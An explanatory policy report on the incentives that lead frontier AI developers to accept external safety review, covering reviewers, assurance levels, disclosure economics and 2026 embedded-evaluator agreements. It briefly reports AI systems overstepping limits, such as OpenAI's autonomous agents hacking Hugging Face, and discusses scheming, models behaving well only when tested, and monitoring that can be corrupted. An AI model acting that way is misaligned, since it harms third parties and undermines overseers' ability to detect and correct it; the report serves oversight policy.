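# Incentives that lead private AI developers to consent to external safety review

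## What external safety review is and why it needs the developer's consent

A few private companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who work on AI policy call these companies frontier developers, or just developers, and call models at or near the highest capability available at the time frontier models. Criminals can use these models for cyberattacks, thieves can steal them, and the models sometimes act in ways nobody intended. External safety review is any examination of a developer's models or safety practices by people outside the company. It can be a few weeks of tests on one model, or a team reading internal documents in the developer's offices. In most places it happens only if the developer agrees.

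Five external reviewers are prominent. METR is a nonprofit, funded by donations, that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI systems. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research specializes in scheming, meaning a model's covert attempts to get around the people who oversee it. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behavior and builds tools for doing so. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does similar testing.

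### What reviewers examine

An external reviewer can test the finished model by giving it questions and tasks, usually through the same interface that paying customers use, and recording the results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outside testers often got the final version only shortly before the public did, and argues that this is too late. Developers use models internally long before release, and a model with bad aims could do harm in that period, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Models can also recognize a test, so their good behavior during testing is weaker evidence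 of safety.

Reviewers therefore also want to see models still in training or in internal use, and the company's safety practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with nearly fifty authors, makes the fullest case for this wider view. It proposes that auditors examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, meaning who decides what and on what evidence. Hardware is included because training a model takes many chips, so a gap in the company's account of its chips may point to a model the auditor wasn't told about.

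A reviewer can assess one part of a company correctly and still be wrong about the company as a whole. For example, the reviewer might find the flagship chatbot well controlled but never see an internal tool with much broader permissions. The company might also loosen a filter a week after the review, so that the system in use no longer matches the one tested.

### Evaluation, audit and embedded evaluators

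An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In June 2026, for example, METR published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the UK institute and CAISI found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. An example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had assessed the danger from AI systems that speed up AI research, and it gave METR the private version of its report and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

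Much outside review has fallen short of what the word "audit" implies. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR declined the label for its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR did that work under nondisclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic doubt, arguing that companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. METR's review of the Anthropic report works as an example largely because Anthropic had written down a threshold. Where a developer has not set one, an outside reviewer can offer an expert opinion but has little to audit against.

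An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside the company for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people from Apollo will spend four months within OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The term refers to the reviewer's position, so an embedded evaluator may carry out evaluations, audits or both.

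### The AI Assurance Levels

Two reviews of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference explicit. The levels rise as the auditor takes less on trust, from AAL-1, where the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value, to AAL-4, where the auditor's conclusion should hold even if the company is trying to cheat.

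| Level | Access and duration | What an auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | The system under review shows no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
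| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least. Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; records of chip use; safety documentation; interviews across departments | The company's own test results hold up on repetition, and staff followed the release rules in the cases sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years. Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to look into anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered chips |
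| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Evasion methods wholly unknown to the designers of the checks |

The January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 immediately as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 next for the companies closest to the state of the art. Those could be, for example, companies that have produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best then available. AAL-1 was already the most rigorous level in practice at the time. The paper describes METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples. METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The paper projects that AAL-2 will be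 feasible by the middle of 2026, given investment in confidentiality protocols and standard methods. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though the paper describes both dates as uncertain. The top level borrows from arms control and could be used to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

By one loose estimate, an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and audits at the upper levels would cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a frontier developer, and the staff time and exposure of its secrets probably matter more to it.

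The people behind the proposal have an interest in its adoption. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and the co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to do some of the work. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI describes itself as a think tank that is not seeking audit customers, and its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former employees of frontier developers. The levels are still useful as definitions, but the costs and dates are rough guesses by advocates.

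### Why the developer has to agree

The company holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. It also holds the logs of training and use, and it employs the people who know how decisions were made. Without the company's permission, an outsider can only send requests to the released product, as any customer can. Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone download and test the model, but outsiders still can't see unreleased models or the company's internal procedures. Even AAL-1 requires something only the company can grant, such as switching off the safety filters to see what the model would do without them.

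Developers have good reason to be cautious about sharing information with reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Privacy law and export controls can also limit what a company may show. Reviewers try to address these concerns. METR (2026), for example, sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. Sharing information still carries risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of an access key for public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

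A contract usually governs what the reviewer may see, for how long, and what the reviewer may publish. Brundage and colleagues found that developers write these contracts case by case, seldom make the terms public, and have substantial influence over the timing and scope of the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges is right about who holds the power, but this does not show that the review is worthless, because a reviewer whom the company can dismiss may still find problems and may be able to tell the public about the dismissal.

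Only a few jurisdictions grant a legal right of access. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and Illinois has passed a law that requires audits.

### Consent to examination, to depth and to publication

A developer can decide separately whether to be examined, how much to show the reviewer, and whether to let the results be published. It can agree to an examination and still refuse most of what the reviewer asks to see, or show the reviewer nearly everything and keep the findings from the public. A company that announces it has "agreed to review" may have agreed only to be examined.

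OpenAI's recent pilots illustrate the gap. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the program that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the participants, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and describes the terms in unusual detail.

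OpenAI consents to six weeks of on-site work by Transluce staff it has approved in advance. Transluce will see a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and safety documentation. It may request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce is barred from publishing any results on internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In terms of the assurance levels, the review has the length of AAL-1 and some of the documents of AAL-2. The ban on publishing about internal-only models matters most, because Apollo Research locates some of the most severe risks in internal use.

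Anthropic has allowed deeper access but limited what reviewers can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. Transluce and Apollo Research negotiated comparable rights to explain the limits of their work. Such rights don't restore the evidence, but they let readers judge how much they are relying on the reviewer's word.

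### What makes review routine

Review is routine when it recurs on a schedule, covers all the leading developers and survives a change of management.

The right schedule depends on what is under review. Brundage and colleagues suggest an in-depth review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, extra reviews after events such as a major training run or an incident, and automated monitoring of things that change daily. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since October 2025, and in a progress report from late that year, METR (2025) made periodic assessment of the whole industry one of its goals.

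External safety review does not cover every major developer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but xAI did not. METR tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026. When coverage is partial, developers that take part bear an expense that their rivals avoid, and the public remains exposed to whichever developer is least careful.

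As long as external review depends on the developer's consent, the hardest condition to meet is that the review lasts. Amodei described Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators as unilateral. If Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, a later chief executive could end the arrangement without breaking any rule.

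## What a developer gains and loses by agreeing to review

A developer that is free to refuse a review will compare what it would lose with what it would gain. The losses come early and fall mostly on the developer, while the gains are less certain and go partly to other people.

### What review costs

Review takes a developer's money and staff time, and the money is the smaller loss. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on how to hold AI companies to account. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) reports that a US Chamber of Commerce group estimated audit costs at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while a working group on certification called the costs modest compared with those of developing the system. Staff time is harder to replace, because the employees who prepare documents, sit for interviews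 and set up access for the reviewer are often the same people who are trying to release the next model.

Delaying a release can cost much more. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, 2026, it gave them first to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI published the detailed safety report, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), 13 days later. A staged launch differs from external review, but a reviewer who needs two weeks with the finished model could delay a release by about as long.

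Review also creates a risk of leaks. A rival could use details of a company's training methods, and a thief who got the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off familiar from arms control, in which the information outsiders need for confidence is often what the other side most needs to protect. Some commenters told NTIA that reviewers could run specific queries on a company's data without receiving the data. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cool-off periods, which usually restrict moves between reviewing and industry jobs.

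A review may also embarrass the company, and developers use contracts to limit that risk. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it. Such a veto makes it safer for the developer to agree to review, but it also makes a favorable report less informative, because readers can't know how an unfavorable one would have read after approval.

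### Findings as evidence in court

A written finding can reach people the developer never meant to show it to. In a US lawsuit, the plaintiff can demand relevant documents, and a confidentiality agreement between the developer and its reviewer doesn't normally stop a court from ordering the developer to hand them over. Regulators can often demand documents too.

Suppose a reviewer writes in March that a model can help users break into hospital networks. The company releases the model in April, and an attack follows in June. The report is now evidence that the company knew of the danger, which makes negligence easier to prove and may increase the damages. Without the review, a plaintiff would have to argue that the company should have known.

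If the company fixes a fault that the review finds, the report becomes evidence of care. Brundage and colleagues count this as a benefit of audits, since the legal standard of care for frontier AI is unsettled and a company can cite a recognized outside assessment in its defense. A company therefore has more reason to fear findings that are too slow or expensive to fix before release. It can have its lawyers commission the review and claim legal privilege over it, but that privilege is hard to keep if the company publishes the results.

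*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the economics literature, describes models in which a duty to disclose every result can lead firms to learn less about quality when learning about it is expensive. A drug company might limit its studies of side effects if it had to publish all of them. By the same logic, a developer that expects reviewers' reports to end up in court has a reason to keep reviewers out, or to ask for their advice orally.

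### What review brings

The most direct gain is that reviewers can find faults before they do harm, as the UK and US government institutes have done in testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists validating its safety claims, guarding against blind spots and building trust among the company's reasons for inviting outsiders. Brundage and colleagues add that close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts, and that safety staff can be pressed to sign off early to meet a launch date. Reviewers who work with several companies can also carry lessons from one to the next.

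Other gains depend on how third parties respond. A good review may win over cautious business customers and government agencies, lower insurance premiums, or qualify the company for legal protection where a statute offers it. Brundage and colleagues expect such benefits but doubt that markets alone will produce enough of them. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, give low priority to selling to businesses or releasing products at all, and others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. One commenter told NTIA that companies have few incentives to commission external audits unless the law, clients or partners demand them.

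Agreeing to review may also help a developer avoid regulation. In comments collected in NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), OpenAI favored voluntary commitments on testing before release, while Anthropic recommended making adversarial testing mandatory. A company that prefers the voluntary system has an interest in showing that it works. But if voluntary review prevents a law, every developer benefits, including those that refused review, so this benefit doesn't give any single company much reason to agree.

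### The choice as an inequality

What a developer gains and loses by agreeing to review matters most if companies' willingness, rather than a shortage of reviewers, is the main constraint. Anthropic staff had pointed to a shortage by 2024, when they described the need for respected outside organizations as an urgent problem that the company couldn't solve directly. In an online discussion that year, a METR staff member conceded that METR couldn't test every leading company's models at short notice, but thought companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck. This was true even for work that needed little of METR's time, such as commenting on a safety policy or having one METR employee observe the company's processes. Companies have since agreed to much deeper reviews, but they still decide whether to allow them.

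A developer that considers only its own interests should consent when

*G* + *R* > *D* + *p* × *L*

Here *G* is the total gain from the review and *R* is the expected cost of refusing, such as lost sales or a hostile regulator. *D* is the direct cost of the review, including delay and the expected loss from leaks. The last term is the probability *p* of a damaging finding multiplied by the loss *L* it would cause.

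To avoid double counting, *G* should include contracts the developer hopes to win, and *R* those it would lose by refusing. The probability *p* should cover only findings that would otherwise stay hidden, because a fault that users would discover within a month will embarrass the company anyway.

The numbers in this example are invented, in millions of dollars. A developer can choose a full review, a shallow one or none.

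| | Full review | Shallow review |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found and fixed | 8 | 1 |
| Credibility and new contracts | 10 | 7 |
| Avoided regulation | 2 | 2 |
| Expected cost of refusing (*R*) | 6 | 6 |
| **Total in favor** | **26** | **16** |
| Fees and staff time | 3 | 1 |
| Delay to release | 12 | 0 |
| Expected loss from leaks | 1 | 1 |
| Damaging finding (*p* × *L*) | 10% × 200 = 20 | 2% × 200 = 4 |
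| **Total against** | **36** | **6** |
| **Net benefit** | **−10** | **+10** |

The developer turns down the full review. A new $12 million government contract that required one would raise the total in favor to $38 million, making a full review better than none. A law that cut the loss from a damaging finding from $200 million to $80 million would have the same effect, because the total against would fall to $24 million, below the current $26 million in favor. The pressures on developers differ mainly in which gain or loss they change.

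| Pressure | Main effect on the inequality |
|---|---|
| Reputation and competition | Raises *G* through credibility, and *R* if people grow suspicious of a refusal |
| Government requests without a penalty | Raises *R* if the company fears worse relations with the government |
| Government contracts | Raises *G* through new sales, or *R* if existing sales depend on review |
| Legal protection | Lowers *L* by limiting what plaintiffs can prove or recover |
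| EU Code of Practice | Raises *G* by making compliance with the AI Act easier to show |
| Laws that require audits | Raises *R* through penalties, and lowers the cost of delay if rivals must wait too |
| Insurers | Raises *G* through lower premiums or wider coverage |
| Investors and business customers | Raises *G* through cheaper capital and more sales, and *R* if they can go elsewhere |

### Why silence does not always count against a developer

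*R* could be large even without any law or contract if people assumed the worst about a developer that refused review. Two economics papers from 1981 explain why they might.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave the label vague or blank but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. Buyers should conclude that a box with a blank label is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should read "at least six" as exactly six.

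The argument works for any kind of quality. If a good seller and a mediocre one make the same vague statement, buyers can't tell them apart and offer a price between what the two products are worth. The good seller can get more by revealing the truth, so it does. Only the mediocre seller still makes the vague statement, so buyers lower their offer. The same thing happens at each lower level of quality, until every seller except the worst has disclosed. Economists call this unraveling.

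Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can hide any of them but can't falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", treating anything missing as bad news, so the salesman can do no better than reveal everything relevant.

This doesn't describe AI. If it did, all but the riskiest developer would invite reviewers in, and governments would have little to do. One of several reasons is that safety claims are often hard to check. Grossman requires claims that a third party can check easily, such as a diamond's weight, unlike a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. "Our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's claim, and Cotra likewise complains that what companies now say about risk is hard to check. A narrower claim, such as that a filter blocks a certain list of requests, is easier to check. Where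 quality is too hard to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty. A carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built, for example, can promise to pay for breakdowns. A developer could similarly accept liability for harm, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may not be its customers, and the worst harms could exceed anything it could pay.

Disclosure also has to be cheap. Dranove and Jin describe models in which disclosure costs money and only firms above some level of quality disclose. For example, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay an amount equal to the quality they expect, and disclosure costs *c*. If every firm below a threshold *t* stays silent, buyers expect silent firms to have an average quality of *t*/2. A firm exactly at the threshold earns the same either way, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, and *t* = 2*c*. At a cost of 10, the bottom fifth of firms stay silent.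 At a cost of 30, the bottom three-fifths do, so silence is no longer a sign that a firm is among the worst.

Milgrom's skeptical buyer also has to know that something is missing. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman can report the most favorable ones. Outsiders seldom know which reviewers asked for access and were refused, and Brundage and colleagues found that companies sometimes don't name even the reviewers they used. People who do notice that information is missing may still infer too little from its absence. In the laboratory games in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), players with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the players on the other side were not skeptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. Dranove and Jin give the example of restaurants, which usually kept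 their hygiene reports private until regulation forced them to publish.

Unlike a seller who knows the quality of its goods, a developer often doesn't know what a reviewer will find. Its silence may only mean that nobody has looked, so a company with bad results can hide among companies that have no results. Even a company that expects a good result may hesitate. Dranove and Jin mention firms that stay silent because disclosing a high score now could oblige them to disclose a lower one later, and a developer with a safe model today can't be sure its next one will be safe.

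A knowledgeable buyer should be able to infer more from a developer's silence if the buyer repeatedly asks every developer the same narrow question. A large customer or a government agency can do this far more easily than the general public.

### Which developers agree, and to what

The developers most likely to receive a damaging finding are the hardest to attract. Suppose a second developer has the same numbers as in the full review above, except that its chance of a damaging finding is 30% instead of 10%. It also has more to learn, so suppose the value of the faults found triples to 24. The total in favor is then 42 and the total against is 76, a shortfall of 34, compared with 10 for the more careful developer.

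If developers behave this way, those that volunteer will tend to be safer than those that don't, so we can infer little about the rest from good results among volunteers. But a refusal is only weak evidence that a particular company is less safe, because it might have a small staff or customers who don't care about reviews.

The $12 million contract is worth the same to both developers and leaves the riskier one $22 million short of consenting. Cutting *L* from $200 million to $80 million is worth $12 million to the careful developer and $36 million to the riskier one, which is enough to make it consent. In this simple model, legal protection therefore attracts risky developers better than a flat reward does, though people who are harmed may bear part of the cost by recovering less.

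Publishing less detail could also lead more developers to agree to review. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that a certifier can sometimes inform the public better by reporting "pass" than by reporting "73 out of 100". A middling firm may not want to advertise a 73, but it will apply for a pass that it shares with better firms, and the public can learn more from the extra participation than it loses from the missing detail. For AI, this would favor publishing short, standardized conclusions over full scores, though doing so would do little to attract a developer that expects to fail.

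A developer can also keep its costs down by agreeing to a shallower review. In the invented example, the shallow review is worth $10 million to the company. The full review is worth only $2 million, even with the $12 million contract, so the company would choose the shallow one and forgo the contract. It would choose the full review only if the contract were worth more than $20 million. If the customer accepted either kind of review, no contract would be large enough, because the company could win it with the shallow one. A reward for review improves safety only to the extent that the reward depends on what the reviewer was able to examine.

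OpenAI's embedded pilots show a milder form of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and OpenAI acted voluntarily, but adds that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. The pilots still go well beyond tests of a finished model.

A developer can also limit what it loses from review by picking a lenient reviewer. One commenter warned NTIA that market incentives, if they had any effect at all, would probably favor lax audits. Dranove and Jin cite research on vehicle emissions tests that supports this worry. An inspector may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes brings in business, so many local motor vehicle departments test inspectors anonymously. Honest reviewers don't fully solve the problem. If three of them make unbiased but imprecise estimates and the company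 publishes only the most favorable, the published estimate will be too favorable on average.

Frontier AI developers have few reviewers to choose from, and at least one, METR, is funded by donations rather than fees from the companies it examines. But a reviewer that takes no money from developers still needs them to invite it back, and this dependence is a greater problem when developers also pay their verifiers. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and a body that oversees the auditors, so that a company gains less by shopping around for an auditor.

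### The cost of going first

Delay is the largest direct cost in the example, and its size depends on what rivals do. If one developer holds back a model for two weeks while the others release theirs, some customers will switch and may not return. If every developer waits, customers have no new rival model to switch to. Suppose the delay costs the first developer $12 million if it waits alone but $1 million if all developers wait. Waiting together then lowers the total cost of a full review from $36 million to $25 million, just below the $26 million in benefits, so the developer consents without any new reward.

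A developer that accepts review before its rivals do gives them time to win customers, and the most careless rival gains as much as any. All the developers could therefore be willing to accept review together while each refuses it alone. OpenAI took on a similar disadvantage in 2026, when it said that its largest planned run of one kind of training remained on hold while smaller runs continued. A competitor that keeps training during such a hold gains ground in the same way, although OpenAI was not waiting for an outside reviewer.

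A law that applies to every developer can remove this disadvantage, and a joint commitment can reduce it if the companies trust one another to keep it. Review can also delay release less if the reviewer works alongside the developer during training, because much of the work can be done before the model is finished. Apollo Research describes a pilot that covers training, evaluation and internal use. If that kind of work can replace some last-minute testing, giving reviewers deeper access could shorten the delay, although the company would have to show them more of its secrets.

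## Reputation and competition between developers

A developer can usually refuse review without attracting attention, because outsiders rarely know who asked for access. Refusal becomes more visible for a time after an incident or a rival's pledge, when journalists ask every company the same question, safety researchers compare the answers in public, and employees ask why their company hasn't done what a competitor has. A developer that agrees can expect favorable coverage and may find it easier to recruit people who care about safety, while one that refuses faces suspicion but no fixed penalty. In 2026 this pressure helped move Anthropic and OpenAI from a cautious pilot in the spring to agreements that put outside reviewers in their offices.

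### The Frontier Risk Report

The year's first large review ran from February 16 to March 16, before the incidents that made review a public issue. METR assessed the danger from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and read their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

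None of the four had a right to approve that public report, though they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR counted the lack of an approval right as progress, since some earlier arrangements had required it to submit reports for approval.

METR also made concessions, such as letting any company leave silently at any point before it had approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn, the public would still have read a report about four companies. xAI and Amazon were absent, but outsiders can't tell from that whether an absent company declined, withdrew or was never invited, so it is hard to hold an absence against anyone.

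The companies could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. It also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It was slow to contest redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central.

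METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier to recruit all four, but reputation puts pressure on developers through such comparisons. The report informed the public about the industry but gave each company little chance to look better than a rival and little reason to fear looking worse.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. METR says an Anthropic staff member initiated the work, separately from the risk report. METR hoped other companies would do the same, and OpenAI had hosted a similar exercise by November. So employees can initiate deeper access for reviewers even without a scandal.

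### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer, OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face. NPR reported that the details shook the AI field and drew public attention to the technology's catastrophic risks. Cotra describes a wave of incidents in which models acted against their developers' intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic then reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

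*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR to carry out an independent audit of the Hugging Face incident. A company has more to gain from an outside investigation after such an incident than at other times, because few people will trust its own account. It also has less to lose, since the most embarrassing fact is already public. But this kind of consent covers a single event and does nothing to ensure another review the following year.

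The incident also strengthened the argument for reviewing models earlier in their development. By the end of September, Apollo Research was calling for embedded evaluators with employee-level access.

### Anthropic's pledge and Altman's reply

Amodei had already proposed something similar in an essay that September, calling on every frontier company to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to providing this access, without waiting for other companies.

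Altman matched the pledge on September 12, at most eleven days later. Mowshowitz describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's, while NPR also connects it with the Hugging Face attack. Both explanations are plausible, since the attack gave OpenAI a reason to make some offer and people would judge that offer against Anthropic's pledge.

Anthropic had a reason to give evaluators access first, despite the drawbacks. Amodei wanted frontier companies to slow down together and presented embedded evaluators as the main way to verify that they were doing so. A promise to slow down is of little use to Anthropic unless its rivals make one too and outsiders can check it. By giving access alone, Anthropic made it awkward for OpenAI to argue that doing so was impossible.

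Gyges was not satisfied with the pledge, pointing out that METR shares a research center with some AI company staff and acknowledges strong social ties between its employees and those of AI companies. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. Gyges also thought METR was too small for the job. These objections concern the choice of reviewer, which a developer still controls after agreeing to be reviewed.

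OpenAI began to give details of its promise on September 22, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes the document's four areas of review and seven principles. The first area is safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the safety case's conditions. In another part of the review, they would test whether safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

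In the document, which came only ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI expected several assessors to take different parts of this work according to their expertise. That is a sensible way to divide a large job, but it is narrower than giving one team the general access of an employee.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute then broke out over what OpenAI's staff could tell reviewers. News emerged on October 1 that the company had dismissed three members of its safety team, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for its audit.

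According to Korbak, OpenAI said orally that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang's account instead concerns access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had granted for recruiting. Wang says the IT department never acted on a request to remove that access. In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and said they had not leaked concerns about a new model to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

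OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR. Outsiders can't determine who is right because the evidence is inside the company.

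The worst outcome feared in the letter did not happen, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later. The dismissals could still make reviews less informative, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three. An embedded evaluator depends on employees to volunteer what the documents leave out. By their own account, METR's contact lost their job over communication with METR, and employees who saw this happen may volunteer less.

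### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15 Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. The team's six members could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic also said that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it examines.

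On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares the arrangements where their terms are public.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six from METR | Six from Apollo Research, plus staff of the other three organizations |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
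| Scope | General use of internal tools and systems | Models, records and staff selected for each assessment |
| Who pays | Donors fund METR; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and workspace |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research and Transluce write their own reports, but Transluce may publish nothing on internal-only models |
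| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and a delay before publication |
| Disputes | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted material and whether its findings depended on it | Transluce can appeal to executives, then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly |

The two METR agreements are the easiest to compare because the reviewer is the same. At Anthropic, METR has general access. At OpenAI, its first task is to look for misaligned behavior, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample intermediate versions of the model and read the monitoring records. This is substantial access to something outsiders seldom see, but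 METR would need a new agreement to follow a suspicion into another part of the company.

Apollo Research will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable.

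Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo would need a log or other record, or OpenAI's confirmation, to publish this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumor, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to surprise it.

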